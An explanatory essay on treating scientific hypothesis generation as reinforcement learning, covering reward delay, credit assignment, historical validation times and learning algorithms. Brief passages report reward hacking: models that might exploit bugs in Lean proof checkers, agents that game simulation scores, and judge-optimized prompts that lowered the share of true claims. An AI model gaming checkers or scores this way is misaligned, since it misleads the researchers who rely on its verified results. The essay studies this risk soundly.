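# Delayed reward and credit assignment between a scientific hypothesis and its validation

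## Scientific research described as a reinforcement-learning problem

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers have used it to build programs that play board games and control machinery, and more recently to improve language models. Scientific research looks like a natural next application. A hypothesis generator is a system, usually a language model, that proposes research ideas and can learn from feedback about them. In principle, that feedback could be whether its hypotheses turn out to be right.

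Scientific research is hard to treat as a reinforcement-learning problem because of its feedback. A chess game ends within hours with an undisputed result, but a hypothesis about the cause of a disease may wait years for its test. A careless laboratory can wrongly reject a true hypothesis, and by the time the answer comes, many other people's ideas have contributed to it. Most of this difficulty falls under two long-standing problems in reinforcement learning, reward delay and credit assignment. Reward delay here is the time between proposing a hypothesis and learning whether it was right. Credit assignment is working out how much each earlier decision or idea contributed to a later outcome.

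### The basic terms and their counterparts in research

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard vocabulary. The right-hand column below gives each term's counterpart in scientific research.

| Term | Meaning | In research |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The program that makes decisions | The hypothesis generator |
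| Environment | What the agent acts on and gets feedback from | Laboratories, trials, and nature itself |
| State | The situation at a given moment | What people know about the hypothesis so far |
| Action | A decision the agent makes | Proposing a hypothesis |
| Policy | A rule giving each action a probability in each state | The generator's tendency to propose one hypothesis rather than another |
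| Reward | A number that arrives after an action | 1 for a validated result, 0 otherwise |
| Return | The sum of rewards from some moment to the end | Whatever validation eventually follows the proposal |
| Value function | The average return to expect from a state | The chance that a hypothesis at its present stage ends up validated |

The agent's goal is to find a policy with the highest expected return. If $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and $T$ is the last step, the return from step $t$ is $Z_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t} r_k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. The value of a state $s$ is $V(s) = \mathbb{E}[Z_t \mid S_t = s]$. When the only reward is a 1 or 0 at the end and $\gamma = 1$, $V(s)$ is the probability of success from state $s$.

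Reward is the signal received after an outcome, and value is a prediction of future reward. An encouraging early experiment raises the value of a hypothesis but produces no reward.

Suppose a generator proposes that a certain protein drives a certain disease. A laboratory first runs an assay, a test on cells or tissue, which the hypothesis passes with probability 0.4. If it passes, a second laboratory independently repeats the work and gets the same result with probability 0.5. If that succeeds too, a clinical trial gives patients a drug that blocks the protein, and the trial succeeds with probability 0.2. Only the trial counts as validation. Out of 100 such hypotheses, 40 pass the assay, 20 are replicated and 4 succeed in the trial.

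The other 96 earn zero. The reward is the same whether a hypothesis failed in the first assay or at the last stage. A pending hypothesis, whose outcome is not yet known, has also earned zero so far. A learning system that treats "no reward yet" as "failed" will learn the wrong lesson from most of the recent work.

Some published systems match the terms of reinforcement learning almost exactly. In *SVGym (SciVerseGym)* (2026), a training environment for crystal discovery, the policy observes a crystal structure, picks an edit, receives a computed score, and repeats until it has used its allotted edits. The whole cycle runs on a computer, so the score comes right after the edit.

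The boundary between agent and environment depends on whether the agent tests its own hypotheses. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) describes an agent that does. Under a fixed experimental budget, it can either propose or revise a hypothesis, or run an experiment. In one test problem, the agent must work out an altered law of gravitation by choosing two masses and a distance and observing the force the environment returns. A generator that only proposes hypotheses leaves the testing to an executor, which may be a person, team or program. The executor's work, called the execution, includes design details, implementation, measurement and analysis, all of which are part of the generator's environment. The generator's reward therefore depends partly on skills it has no influence over.

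The agent also never sees the whole state. Researchers see only assay readings and trial results, from which they have to infer whether the protein drives the disease. This setting is formally called a partially observable Markov decision process. *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (2026) uses it to model hypothesis testing on datasets. The agent sees the hypothesis and the data, but the environment may hide the material used to check its answer.

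### Minsky's question

In 1961, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, posed the credit assignment problem, which is how a learning program should divide the credit for a success among the decisions that led to it. A game of chess or checkers ends in a win or a loss, but "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions" (Minsky, quoted in Pignatelli et al.).

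Minsky considered the crudest method, splitting the credit for a win evenly among the decisions that led to it. If a win took a million decisions, each gets a millionth. He thought this could work where the decisions are largely independent of one another, but that machines that decide this way are correspondingly weak at solving problems. For harder problems he wanted a local definition of success, so that a program is rewarded for reaching a subgoal before the game ends. The idea is still in use. Periodic Labs is one of the companies building automated laboratories whose measurements would serve as the reward. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*, its goal is a high-temperature superconductor, and it expects to reach many subgoals on the way, including autonomous synthesis.

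Researchers have since divided the problem into temporal and structural credit assignment. Tavakoli (2021), in *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, defines temporal credit assignment as determining which actions in a sequence of experiences contributed to the outcome. Structural credit assignment means determining which of the components that produced a single action deserve the credit. Work specifically on the temporal form dates back at least to Sutton's 1984 thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*. The two forms also have different standard tools. *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) names temporal-difference learning, which learns from successive predictions, for the temporal form, and backpropagation, which traces an error back through the parts of a neural network, for the structural form.

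The protein example involves both forms of credit assignment. Before stating the hypothesis, the generator may have chosen the disease, picked out an odd result in an old paper, and settled on one protein among several. Working out which of those steps mattered is the temporal problem. The structural problem is to identify which parts of the hypothesis were responsible for a success, such as the protein, the type of cell it acts in, or the stage of disease at which it acts. A trial could succeed, for example, even if the hypothesis named the right protein but the wrong cell type. When several agents take part, Pignatelli and colleagues treat identifying the responsible agent as a separate problem.

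An action that precedes a success does not necessarily deserve credit for it. Pignatelli and colleagues give a small example in which the agent chooses between two actions at every step, but only the first choice determines whether the reward comes. The later choices also precede the reward but have no effect on it.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, defines a decision's credit as the average outcome with that decision minus the average outcome with a stated alternative. Both averages start from the same state and treat all later steps in the same way. For research, that would mean running a field forward twice from the same day, once with the protein hypothesis and once with whatever the generator would otherwise have proposed. This is possible in a simulator but mostly not in a laboratory, and a written record of what happened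 can be a poor substitute. Zhang proves that a log of text, actions and outcomes may not determine even whether the credit is positive or negative.

Suppose, for example, that a generator proposes enzymes whenever its partner laboratory happens to be well equipped for enzymes, and receptors whenever the laboratory is well equipped for receptors. Every test succeeds, and the log omits the equipment. Enzymes might have succeeded with either set of equipment and receptors only with receptor equipment, or the reverse might be true. The log is identical in both cases, so analyzing it cannot show which kind of proposal deserves more credit.

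### Training on promise and training on outcomes

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Those probabilities are its policy, and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. To train the model by reward, engineers commonly have it write several responses to the same prompt, score each finished response, and adjust the model's parameters so that tokens in above-average responses become more probable and tokens in below-average ones less probable. In Zhang's account, the score came at first from a reward model, a second network that predicts which responses people prefer, and later from direct checks, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. One score usually covers the whole response, and common methods give every token the same share of it, as in Minsky's even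 split. When DeepSeek-R1 attempts hard competition problems, the score is divided among about 23,000 tokens on average.

Either a score for a hypothesis's promise or a score for its test outcome could train a hypothesis generator. A score for promise requires no experiment, so it is available as soon as the model stops writing. *COGTRL* (2026), for instance, trains a model to propose research methods and grades each step of a method from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including scientific plausibility, novelty, testability and potential impact. The model learns to write what the grader rates highly, and whether it also learns to be right depends on how closely the ratings match the truth. A score for the outcome avoids this dependence on the grader's judgment if the test is sound, but it is available only after the test is over.

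Optimizing hypotheses for a judge's ratings can make them less likely to be true. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) used claims about how changes to a small neural network or its training settings affect its accuracy. Every combination had already been measured and tabulated, so anyone could check the claims. An optimizer then rewrote the instructions and selection steps around the generating model to raise the ratings of a language-model judge, which scored novelty and quality. The ratings rose, but the share of claims that were true fell by 46 to 68 percent across three generating models and two sets of tables. This happened because the rewritten instructions banned two types of claim that experts supposedly find obvious, and those types were the most often true.

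This was a single optimizer run that changed the models' prompts but not their parameters, so it does not show that training on judged promise always goes this way. But it does show how a judge that rewards surprise can push a generator to give up claims that are unsurprising because they are true.

### What makes research harder than a game

Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality with little noise, and the score ranks solutions instead of just passing or failing them. Wei's example of a task that is hard to verify is a novel diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes a moment to propose and years to test. The protein hypothesis does badly on nearly all five properties. Its trial is slow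 and noisy, patients cannot join a thousand trials at once, and the result is a yes or a no.

A hypothesis generator faces four difficulties. The outcome is late, and before the trial results arrive the generator may have proposed thousands of further hypotheses without learning anything from the first. The outcome also depends on execution, because a faulty reagent in the assay produces the same zero reward as a wrong hypothesis. It has many contributors, since one group may have linked the protein to the disease years earlier and another may have designed the drug. Finally, until the outcome is known, an interim estimate, which is a prediction of the result, must stand in for it.

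### Where the mapping is loose

A reward of 1 for a validated result and 0 for anything else is convenient, but science has no agreed reward function. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) separates the probability that a hypothesis is true from its importance and from the feasibility of testing it. A conservative hypothesis may be likely but unimportant, while a radical one may be unlikely but transformative. Because the simple reward ignores importance, an unimportant hypothesis with a 0.9 chance of validation has a higher expected reward than twenty protein hypotheses at 0.04 each combined. A generator trained on this reward would learn to propose unimportant hypotheses that are likely to be validated.

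*Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) proposes a richer reward. It adds up knowledge progress, information gained, the quality of revisions and the quality of validation, then subtracts cost and risk, with a separate weight on each of the six terms. Someone has to choose the weights, and the choice affects what kind of research the system learns to do. The paper also counts it as progress to show that an effect does not replicate, which the simple reward gives no credit for. It requires the evidence for a result to come from something that the proposing system does not control, a condition worth keeping under any reward.

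A chess program can play the same opening a million times, but a hypothesis generator can rarely repeat an action under the original conditions, because a discovery happens only once and changes the state of the field for everyone.

A hypothesis is validated when it passes the test agreed to settle it, and fields agree on different tests. Mathematicians accept a checked proof. A crystal designer might accept a computed property or insist that someone make the crystal. The protein example defines the trial as the last stage, but a cell biologist with no interest in drugs might reasonably stop at the independent replication. By that standard, 20 of the 100 hypotheses would count as validated instead of 4, even though the facts about the proteins would be the same.

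Even with complete data, researchers need a threshold for counting a claim as true. Yang and Shi counted a claim about network design as true only if the effect ran in the same direction on all three of their image datasets and was at least 2 percentage points on each. Of 1,740 possible claims, 198 qualified; with a 3-point threshold, only 108 would have. One claim that a model often proposed held in the stated direction on every dataset but fell 0.07 percentage points short on one, so it was counted as false. Yang and Shi fixed the threshold before generating any claims, which kept them from changing it after seeing which claims fell just short.

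## How long hypotheses wait for validation

The delay between a hypothesis and its validation ranges from minutes to centuries, depending on the field. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof in minutes. A new drug is typically approved 36 years after research on its biological target begins to grow rapidly, and some theories in astronomy had no decisive test for far longer than that. Most of the systematic measurements come from medicine, and they differ largely because researchers chose different start and end points.

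### Medicine

Writers on medical research often say that it takes 17 years to reach clinical practice. Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, point out that three studies arrived at this figure although they measured different but overlapping parts of the process. An earlier review, which theirs updates, gathered 23 papers on time lags in health research and found few that were comparable. The papers measured from different starting points, such as a patent, ethical approval or a first publication, to different endpoints, such as a clinical guideline or a drug's approval.

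One origin of the 17-year figure is a 2000 article by Balas and Boren, which *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?* re-examines. Balas and Boren got the figure by averaging several earlier studies. They then made their own estimate for nine clinical areas, counting from the publication of a landmark study. Use of the finding grew by about 3.2 percentage points a year, so it took 15.6 years to reach half of its possible use. Getting the evidence into reviews and textbooks took 6.3 of those years, and getting it into practice took the other 9.3. *So what?* reports a newer measurement by Khan and colleagues, which also starts at publication. The wait ranged from 13 to 21 years for five cancer-control practices, including mammography and advice to quit smoking.

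Most of the 17 years passes after somebody has tested the idea. A hypothesis generator could receive its reward when the test result comes in, without waiting for doctors to change their habits, so most of that time is not reward delay.

Studies that follow drugs up to approval come closer, though they also start counting at different points. McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, examined 138 drugs that the US regulator approved from 2010 to 2014. For 102 of them, they could identify the year when publications about the drug's target began to grow exponentially, and they counted from that year. They also cite Eder and colleagues, who counted from the publication that identified the target or the first promising compound. *Which experimental factors govern successful animal-to-human translation in multiple sclerosis drug development?* counts from the first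 animal study, *Breast cancer drugs* from the application to begin human testing, and *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* from phase I, the first stage of human trials.

| Clock starts at | Drugs | Years to approval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off of research on the target | Approved 2010–2014 | 36 (median) | McNamee and colleagues |
| Publication identifying the target or first compound | First of their kind, approved 1999–2013 | 22 (median) | Eder and colleagues, in McNamee and colleagues |
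| First animal study | Multiple sclerosis | 9 (median) | *Which experimental factors* |
| Application to test in humans | Breast cancer | 7.8 (median) | *Breast cancer drugs* |
| Start of human trials | Approved 2010–2014 | 8 (median) | McNamee and colleagues |
| Phase I | Data from 2011–2020 | About 10.5 | *Valuation of Medical Innovation* |

The measured wait for the protein hypothesis in the previous section should start on the day the generator states it. Eder's figure of 22 years is the closest match. The 36-year figure includes a long period before anyone knew enough to propose the drug, and the figures for human trials leave out all the laboratory work.

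New ideas may wait longer for validation than these medians suggest. McNamee and colleagues found that drugs spent an average of 11.5 years in human trials when the trials began while research on the target was still growing exponentially, compared with 8.5 years when they began after that growth had slowed. Most drugs that a generator proposes against little-studied proteins would fall in the slower group.

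Failures also tend to arrive later than successes. The multiple sclerosis drugs that were approved took a median of 9 years from first animal study to approval, while those that failed took 11 years to clinical failure, although with about 20 drugs in each analysis the gap could be chance. Trials with null or negative results also took six to eight years to publish, compared with four to five for positive ones, according to a finding cited in the earlier review of 23 papers. In both cases, the first results a learning system received would make its hypotheses look better than they are.

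*Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis et al., 2008), which the blog Science-Based Medicine quotes at length, examined treatments that at least one study with a thousand or more citations had claimed to be effective between 1990 and 2004. The median gap between the first paper or patent on the substance and the highly cited claim was 24 years, and the middle half of the gaps fell between 14 and 44 years.

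A claim can be highly cited without being validated, and later studies contradicted some of these claims or found smaller effects. For those treatments, the median gap was 44 years, compared with 17 years for treatments whose claims held up or went unchallenged. The long gaps came from substances such as vitamin E and estrogens, which had been available for decades before observational studies in the 1990s reported that they had implausibly large survival benefits.

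Working backwards from famous treatments leaves out the ideas that never led to one. The same article cites a study that worked forwards from 101 very promising claims published in major basic science journals between 1979 and 1983. By 2003, five had led to a licensed treatment, and only one of those was widely used. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* reports that only a quarter of such findings had led to a clinical trial after 20 years. The other three quarters still had no trial result, good or bad.

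### Computation and mathematics

The delay almost disappears when a computer can run the whole test. Yang and Shi could check a claim about network design by looking it up in a table. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes AlphaEvolve, a system that takes a problem written as code and a way to score solutions. It generates many candidate programs, keeps those that score highest, and produces the next generation from them without human help. Thousands of rounds of feedback can take place while a biologist waits for cells to grow.

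A fast score validates only claims that a computer can settle. For a physical hypothesis, it is an interim estimate. When AlphaEvolve searches for a catalyst, a chemist still has to make and measure its top candidates. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, also from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) warn that simulations are often crude approximations of physical processes and that automated agents are good at finding solutions that score well without meeting the real objective. They recommend using simulations to filter hypotheses before an experiment, but not to replace the experiment.

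Mathematics has both very long and very short delays. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers in 1859, and it went unproved for 167 years. On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof. He works for the AI company Anthropic and found the proof with its model Claude, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note, rather than a conventional paper, with source code for Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

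The code ran to 17 million lines, far more than any referee could read, but checking it took about a day. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed that the code compiled, that several independent checking programs accepted it, and that the theorem it proved was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already written it in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. The last check was necessary because a correct proof of a slightly different statement would not have settled the hypothesis. One checking program accepted the full proof in 27 minutes 42 seconds and another in 3 minutes 15 seconds, each on a machine running dozens of parallel threads (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

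The speed depended on having the proof in Lean from the start, because checking a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose can be a research project of its own. In 2020 the mathematician Johan Commelin considered translating a difficult human-written proof by Peter Scholze into Lean and thought it could take a year or more, according to Quanta Magazine (2021). Scholze was not entirely sure the proof was right.

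Fast checkers can also have faults. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that AI models became very good in 2026 at finding bugs in Lean's checkers, which raised the worry that a model might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen a model try this unless asked to. Even so, he wrote one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof with an accompanying formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof.

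In mathematics, the delay depends on what the system proposes. A system that writes proofs in Lean can be rewarded within minutes or hours. A system that proposes conjectures may have to wait until someone finds a proof, and the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is still unproven.

### Theories that waited for centuries

In *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the largest scientific ideas are especially poorly suited to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains models on tasks whose answers a program can check. It has worked very well in coding and mathematics, and some people expect it to work in science because science is also verifiable. Drawing on his interview with the physicist Michael Nielsen, Patel disagrees because verifying a theory can take centuries, and in the meantime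 the better theory can make worse predictions.

Heliocentrism, the theory that the Earth orbits the Sun, is Patel's main example of a long wait. Aristarchus proposed it in the 3rd century BC. If the Earth moves, nearby stars should appear to shift over a year, an effect called stellar parallax. The stars were too far away for anyone to see this shift, and ancient critics took its apparent absence as a reason to reject the theory. Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel first measured the shift successfully in 1838, some 2,000 years after Aristarchus.

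Copernicus revived the heliocentric theory in 1543, and Patel uses his model to show how a better theory can look worse. Ptolemy's model had the Sun and planets moving around the Earth on epicycles, small circles whose centres travel along larger ones. Generations of astronomers had adjusted it to fit their observations. In Patel's account, Copernicus's model was less accurate than Ptolemy's and no simpler. Ptolemy had allowed planets to move uniformly about an off-centre point, which roughly imitated their true elliptical orbits. Copernicus disliked this device, so he dropped it and had to add epicycles to compensate. A hypothesis generator rewarded in 1543 for predicting planetary positions would have learned to refine Ptolemy's model.

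Better measurements made Prout's partly correct hypothesis look worse. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, because most measured weights were close to whole numbers. Chlorine's weight was measured at 35.5. Prout's followers suggested that the samples were impure, but no chemical reaction removed the supposed impurity, and more precise measurement gave 35.46, which was no easier to explain. Almost a century passed before scientists realized that an element can be a mixture of isotopes, atoms that behave alike chemically but differ in weight. Natural chlorine contains roughly three atoms of weight 35 for every one of weight 37, so its average weight is about 35.5.

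Patel concludes that it is hard to train a system by reinforcement to make large conceptual breakthroughs. A community of AI scientists would also need members that stubbornly pursue unpromising ideas for decades, as Prout's followers did, because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will be productive.

Patel himself supplies much of the historical evidence against so strong a conclusion. Astronomers accepted that the Earth moves before stellar parallax was measured in 1838. Copernicus's theory explained from the start why planets sometimes appear to travel backwards across the sky, which Ptolemy had to build in separately. It also implied that Venus should show phases like the Moon's, which Galileo observed in 1610. In 1687 Newton published a single theory of gravity that covered the planets, falling objects and the tides, a unification Nielsen finds especially compelling. In the 1720s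 James Bradley, while looking for parallax, found a different yearly shift in the stars that the Earth's motion causes. Useful evidence therefore came with Copernicus's book and again 67, 144 and about 185 years later, while parallax took 295 years.

Hendrik Lorentz had much of the mathematics of relativity before Einstein, but he explained it as an effect of moving through the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light. Physicists came to prefer Einstein's interpretation well before about 1940, when measurements showed that fast-moving particles called muons decay more slowly, as relativity predicts.

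This interim evidence was useful but incomplete. The phases of Venus were evidence against Ptolemy's model but not against Tycho Brahe's, in which the planets circled the Sun while the Sun circled the Earth. Albert Michelson believed in the ether until he died, even though his own experiments had failed to detect it. The examples are also all theories that were eventually accepted. Judging how far to trust signs such as unification would require counting the theories that showed the same signs and then failed, which neither Patel nor Nielsen attempts.

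Patel replies that scientists rely on judgment that nobody understands well enough to write down, let alone turn into a reward. A value model learns to predict outcomes from examples, so nobody has to write the judgment down. But it needs many examples with known outcomes, and there have been few scientific revolutions to learn from. Nielsen adds that scientists already apply the methods that worked before, so science gets stuck where those methods fail. A value model trained on past successes may therefore be least reliable on the most important ideas.

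Most hypotheses are far more modest than heliocentrism. Google DeepMind describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Peltz chose two candidates, and Co-Scientist, the company's hypothesis-generating system, chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the fibrosis. Five drugs are too few to show much about which of them chooses better, but a laboratory could test all five without a new theory of the liver. Patel's argument is about large conceptual breakthroughs, so it doesn't rule out training on hypotheses of this size.

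### The queue for physical tests

Even modest hypotheses need laboratory work, and AI systems can now produce them much faster than laboratories can test them. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before the team had published its answer, Penadés described the problem to Google's AI system Co-Scientist. According to Google DeepMind, the system returned five ranked explanations within two days. The first was the team's own hypothesis, that some superbugs acquire tails from viruses and use them to move between host species. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, which it did not.

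Co-Scientist proposed the hypothesis in two days, but the team's decade also included the experiments that showed it was right. Without those results, nobody reading Co-Scientist's list of five hypotheses could have known that the first was correct. Part of the answer had also already been published, since Penadés's laboratory reported in 2023 that these genetic elements take tails from viruses. Google DeepMind suggests that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved the team years. That is plausible, but they would still have had to do the experiments to test it.

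The case suggests that a laboratory can avoid the delay by scoring a generator's proposals against an unpublished result it already has. Few such results exist, however, and each becomes much less useful as a test once it is published.

When a generator proposes hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them, the wait for a test keeps growing. Suppose a laboratory can test 50 hypotheses a year and a generator proposes 1,000. After one year, 950 are waiting, and a hypothesis that joins the end of the queue will wait 19 years. After two years, the wait is 38 years. In general, if a generator proposes $\lambda$ hypotheses a year and laboratories can test $\mu$, with $\lambda > \mu$, a hypothesis that joins the queue after $t$ years will wait $(\lambda - \mu)t/\mu$ years. Doubling the laboratory's capacity to 100 tests a year would cut the wait after the first year from 19 years to 9.

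Real laboratories pick the hypotheses that look best instead of testing them in order of arrival, so a few are tested promptly and most are never tested. The generator therefore receives feedback only on hypotheses that somebody already found promising. Tomašev and colleagues expect that without large investments in research facilities, automated idea generation "will merely shift the backlog to the laboratory bench". They also expect better ways of ranking ideas before expensive tests to be highly valuable.

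Mathematical proofs that are not in a formal language also queue for human review. Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's work on the proof-writing system Aletheia, warns of "proof indigestion", in which AI produces results faster than people can review them. More computing power can speed up the automatic checking that Luong proposes, but it does much less to shorten a queue of physical experiments.

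Several companies, including Google DeepMind, are building automated laboratories, and the US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a national network of facilities. Robots can run more experiments in parallel, but each cell culture still takes just as long to grow. Better technology does not always lower costs. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, even though the price of sequencing a human genome has dropped by several orders of magnitude.

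The number of patients willing to take part also limits clinical trials. Tomašev and colleagues point out that AI could worsen this shortage by succeeding at personalized medicine. A trial of a treatment for a narrow group of patients has fewer people to recruit from, so it takes longer to enrol enough of them for a reliable result.

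## What a long delay does to a learning algorithm

A ten-year delay between proposing a hypothesis and receiving the reward affects a learning algorithm the same way whether the hypothesis spent those years in a queue or in a trial. The decisions and events during the delay do matter, and reinforcement learning researchers usually measure delay by counting these steps rather than years. A drug hypothesis may take 22 years and pass through only three recorded stages, while a language-model agent may take a hundred steps in an hour. Long waits and long chains of steps cause different problems, and most published remedies address long chains.

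### Discounting

With an annual discount factor of $\gamma$, a reward of 1 that arrives $d$ years from now counts for $\gamma^d$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward 17 years away counts for about 0.17, and one 22 years away for about 0.10.

Discounting changes which hypotheses the generator prefers only when some take longer to test than others, because equal delays shrink all the rewards by the same factor. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, a hypothesis that takes ten years longer to test than another must be nearly three times as likely to succeed to have the same expected return. A generator trained with this discount will therefore drift towards hypotheses that are quick to test.

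Engineers can avoid the problem by setting $\gamma$ to 1, as Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues did in *RUDDER* (2018), a study of learning from delayed rewards. Some discounting is still defensible, because patients would rather have a treatment sooner. But a factor of 0.9 a year is steep for that purpose, since it makes a cure in 22 years worth about a tenth of the same cure today.

### Fewer rounds of learning

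If each outcome takes $d$ years, a generator that runs for $Y$ years can complete at most $Y/d$ rounds of proposing hypotheses, receiving the outcomes, and using them to propose better hypotheses. With a ten-year delay, 40 years is enough for four rounds. Proposing hypotheses every year instead of every ten years produces ten overlapping series, each still limited to four rounds.

Testing many hypotheses in parallel gives more data per round. If 4 percent of hypotheses of a certain kind succeed, 100 tests estimate that rate with a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and 1,000 tests reduce the error to about 0.6. But the extra tests only improve estimates for the kinds of hypothesis that the generator already proposes. Running AlphaEvolve's first round a thousand times would probably achieve far less than running a thousand successive rounds, because none of the programs could build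 on another's success.

### Noise from the events in between

The same choice can lead to different rewards, depending on what happens afterwards. The variance of the reward measures this spread. Without discounting, it follows a recursive formula that Arjona-Medina and colleagues use to analyse delay:

$$V(s,a) = \mathrm{Var}[r] + \mathrm{Var}[q(s',a')] + \mathbb{E}[V(s',a')]$$

Here $V(s,a)$ is the variance of the return after action $a$ in state $s$ (earlier, $V$ was the value function), $r$ is the immediate reward, $q(s',a')$ is the expected return from the next state and action, and the last term is the average variance still to come. Each later event therefore adds its own variance to the estimate for every earlier choice.

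The protein hypothesis has chances of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2 of passing the assay, the replication and the trial, so the variance of the reward is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384. The assay contributes 0.0024 of this, the replication 0.0040 and the trial 0.0320. The trial, the event furthest from the generator's decision, accounts for 83 percent of the variance.

When the reward is only a 0 or a 1, its variance is bounded, so extra stages make learning harder by shrinking the difference in success rate between good and bad choices. If one kind of hypothesis succeeds 8 percent of the time and another 4 percent, a laboratory would need to test about 280 of each for the difference to be twice its standard error. If another stage rejects half of all hypotheses at random, such as a funding decision unrelated to their merit, the success rates fall to 4 and 2 percent, and the number needed rises to about 580 of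 each.

There is no general rule for how fast the noise grows with the number of decisions. Zhang estimates that a hundred turns make the signal for each action roughly a hundred times worse than a single turn does, but says later in the same survey that the growth depends on how the actions are related and on which sequences of actions the model produces.

### Learning from outcomes or from the next estimate

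Algorithms can estimate the value of a state in two main ways, and delay causes a different problem for each. In Monte Carlo learning, the algorithm waits until an attempt is over and then moves its estimate for every state it passed through towards the final result. With enough attempts, each estimate settles at the average of the outcomes that followed.

In temporal-difference learning, the algorithm updates its estimate after every step, using its own estimate for the next state as a stand-in for the outcome:

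$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves an estimate. Suppose the current estimates are 0.02 for a newly proposed hypothesis and 0.10 for one that has passed its assay. When a new hypothesis passes, an algorithm with $\alpha = 0.1$ raises the first estimate to 0.028 that day, whereas a Monte Carlo learner makes no change until the trial is over.

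Monte Carlo estimates have the variance described above because they depend on everything that happens before the outcome. One noisy event late in a sequence makes the estimates noisier for all the earlier states that can lead to it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of affected states can grow exponentially with the delay at first, then roughly linearly.

Temporal-difference learning has less variance because each update depends on only one step, but it introduces bias, or systematic error. If the estimated value of passing the assay is 0.10 and the true value is 0.05, every update based on that estimate pushes the estimate for the stage before it too high. The error persists until trial results correct the estimate for the last stage and further updates carry the correction back through the earlier stages.

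The correction moves backwards slowly, one state at a time. Suppose all estimates start at zero and the only reward comes at the end. The first success changes only the estimate for the last state. A later attempt changes the estimate for the second-to-last state when it passes through that state, and so on. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that the first update to a state $i$ steps before the last is $\alpha^{i+1}$ times the reward, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the last state's first update is a tenth of the reward, and the first update to the state three steps earlier is a ten-thousandth.

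A standard remedy, the eligibility trace, passes part of each correction directly to earlier steps. That part is multiplied by $\gamma\lambda$ for each step back, where $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, about 35 percent of a correction reaches a decision ten steps back and 2.5 percent reaches one 35 steps back.

This slowness depends on the number of steps, so it would hardly affect three stages spread over 22 years. It matters much more for the decisions a generator makes before it states a hypothesis, such as which papers to read and which odd result to follow up, because an agent might make hundreds of them.

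Temporal-difference learning and eligibility traces also give the most credit to whatever happened shortly before the reward. Pignatelli and colleagues point out that this misassigns credit when the decisive action was long ago and nothing since has affected the outcome. If a drug trial succeeds in 2048, the generator's proposals from 2047 had nothing to do with it. Researchers can easily avoid this mistake because the trial's records identify the drug and the hypothesis behind it, but the records don't show which of the generator's earlier decisions led to the hypothesis.

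In practice, the choice between the two methods often depends on the resources each requires. Zhang describes AgentPRM, a 2025 system that scores the steps of language-model agents. A Monte Carlo approach would restart the agent from each step and let it finish several times, running real software and making real requests each time. AgentPRM uses temporal-difference learning instead and reportedly needs about an eighth as much data. Restarting a drug programme from the day of its assay would cost far more, so there is even more reason to learn from intermediate estimates in research, provided that they are good enough.

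### RUDDER and redistributed rewards

RUDDER, a method from Arjona-Medina and colleagues, is designed to remove the delay by moving the reward to the point where the outcome became more or less likely. They tested it on a small artificial task called The Choice. The program chooses between two branches, then moves at random through a series of states that raise or lower its final score. These random changes average out to zero, but the better branch also carries a fixed bonus. Only the first choice matters, and the program receives its score only at the end. The task is solved once the program reliably picks the better branch, except when it chooses at random to explore.

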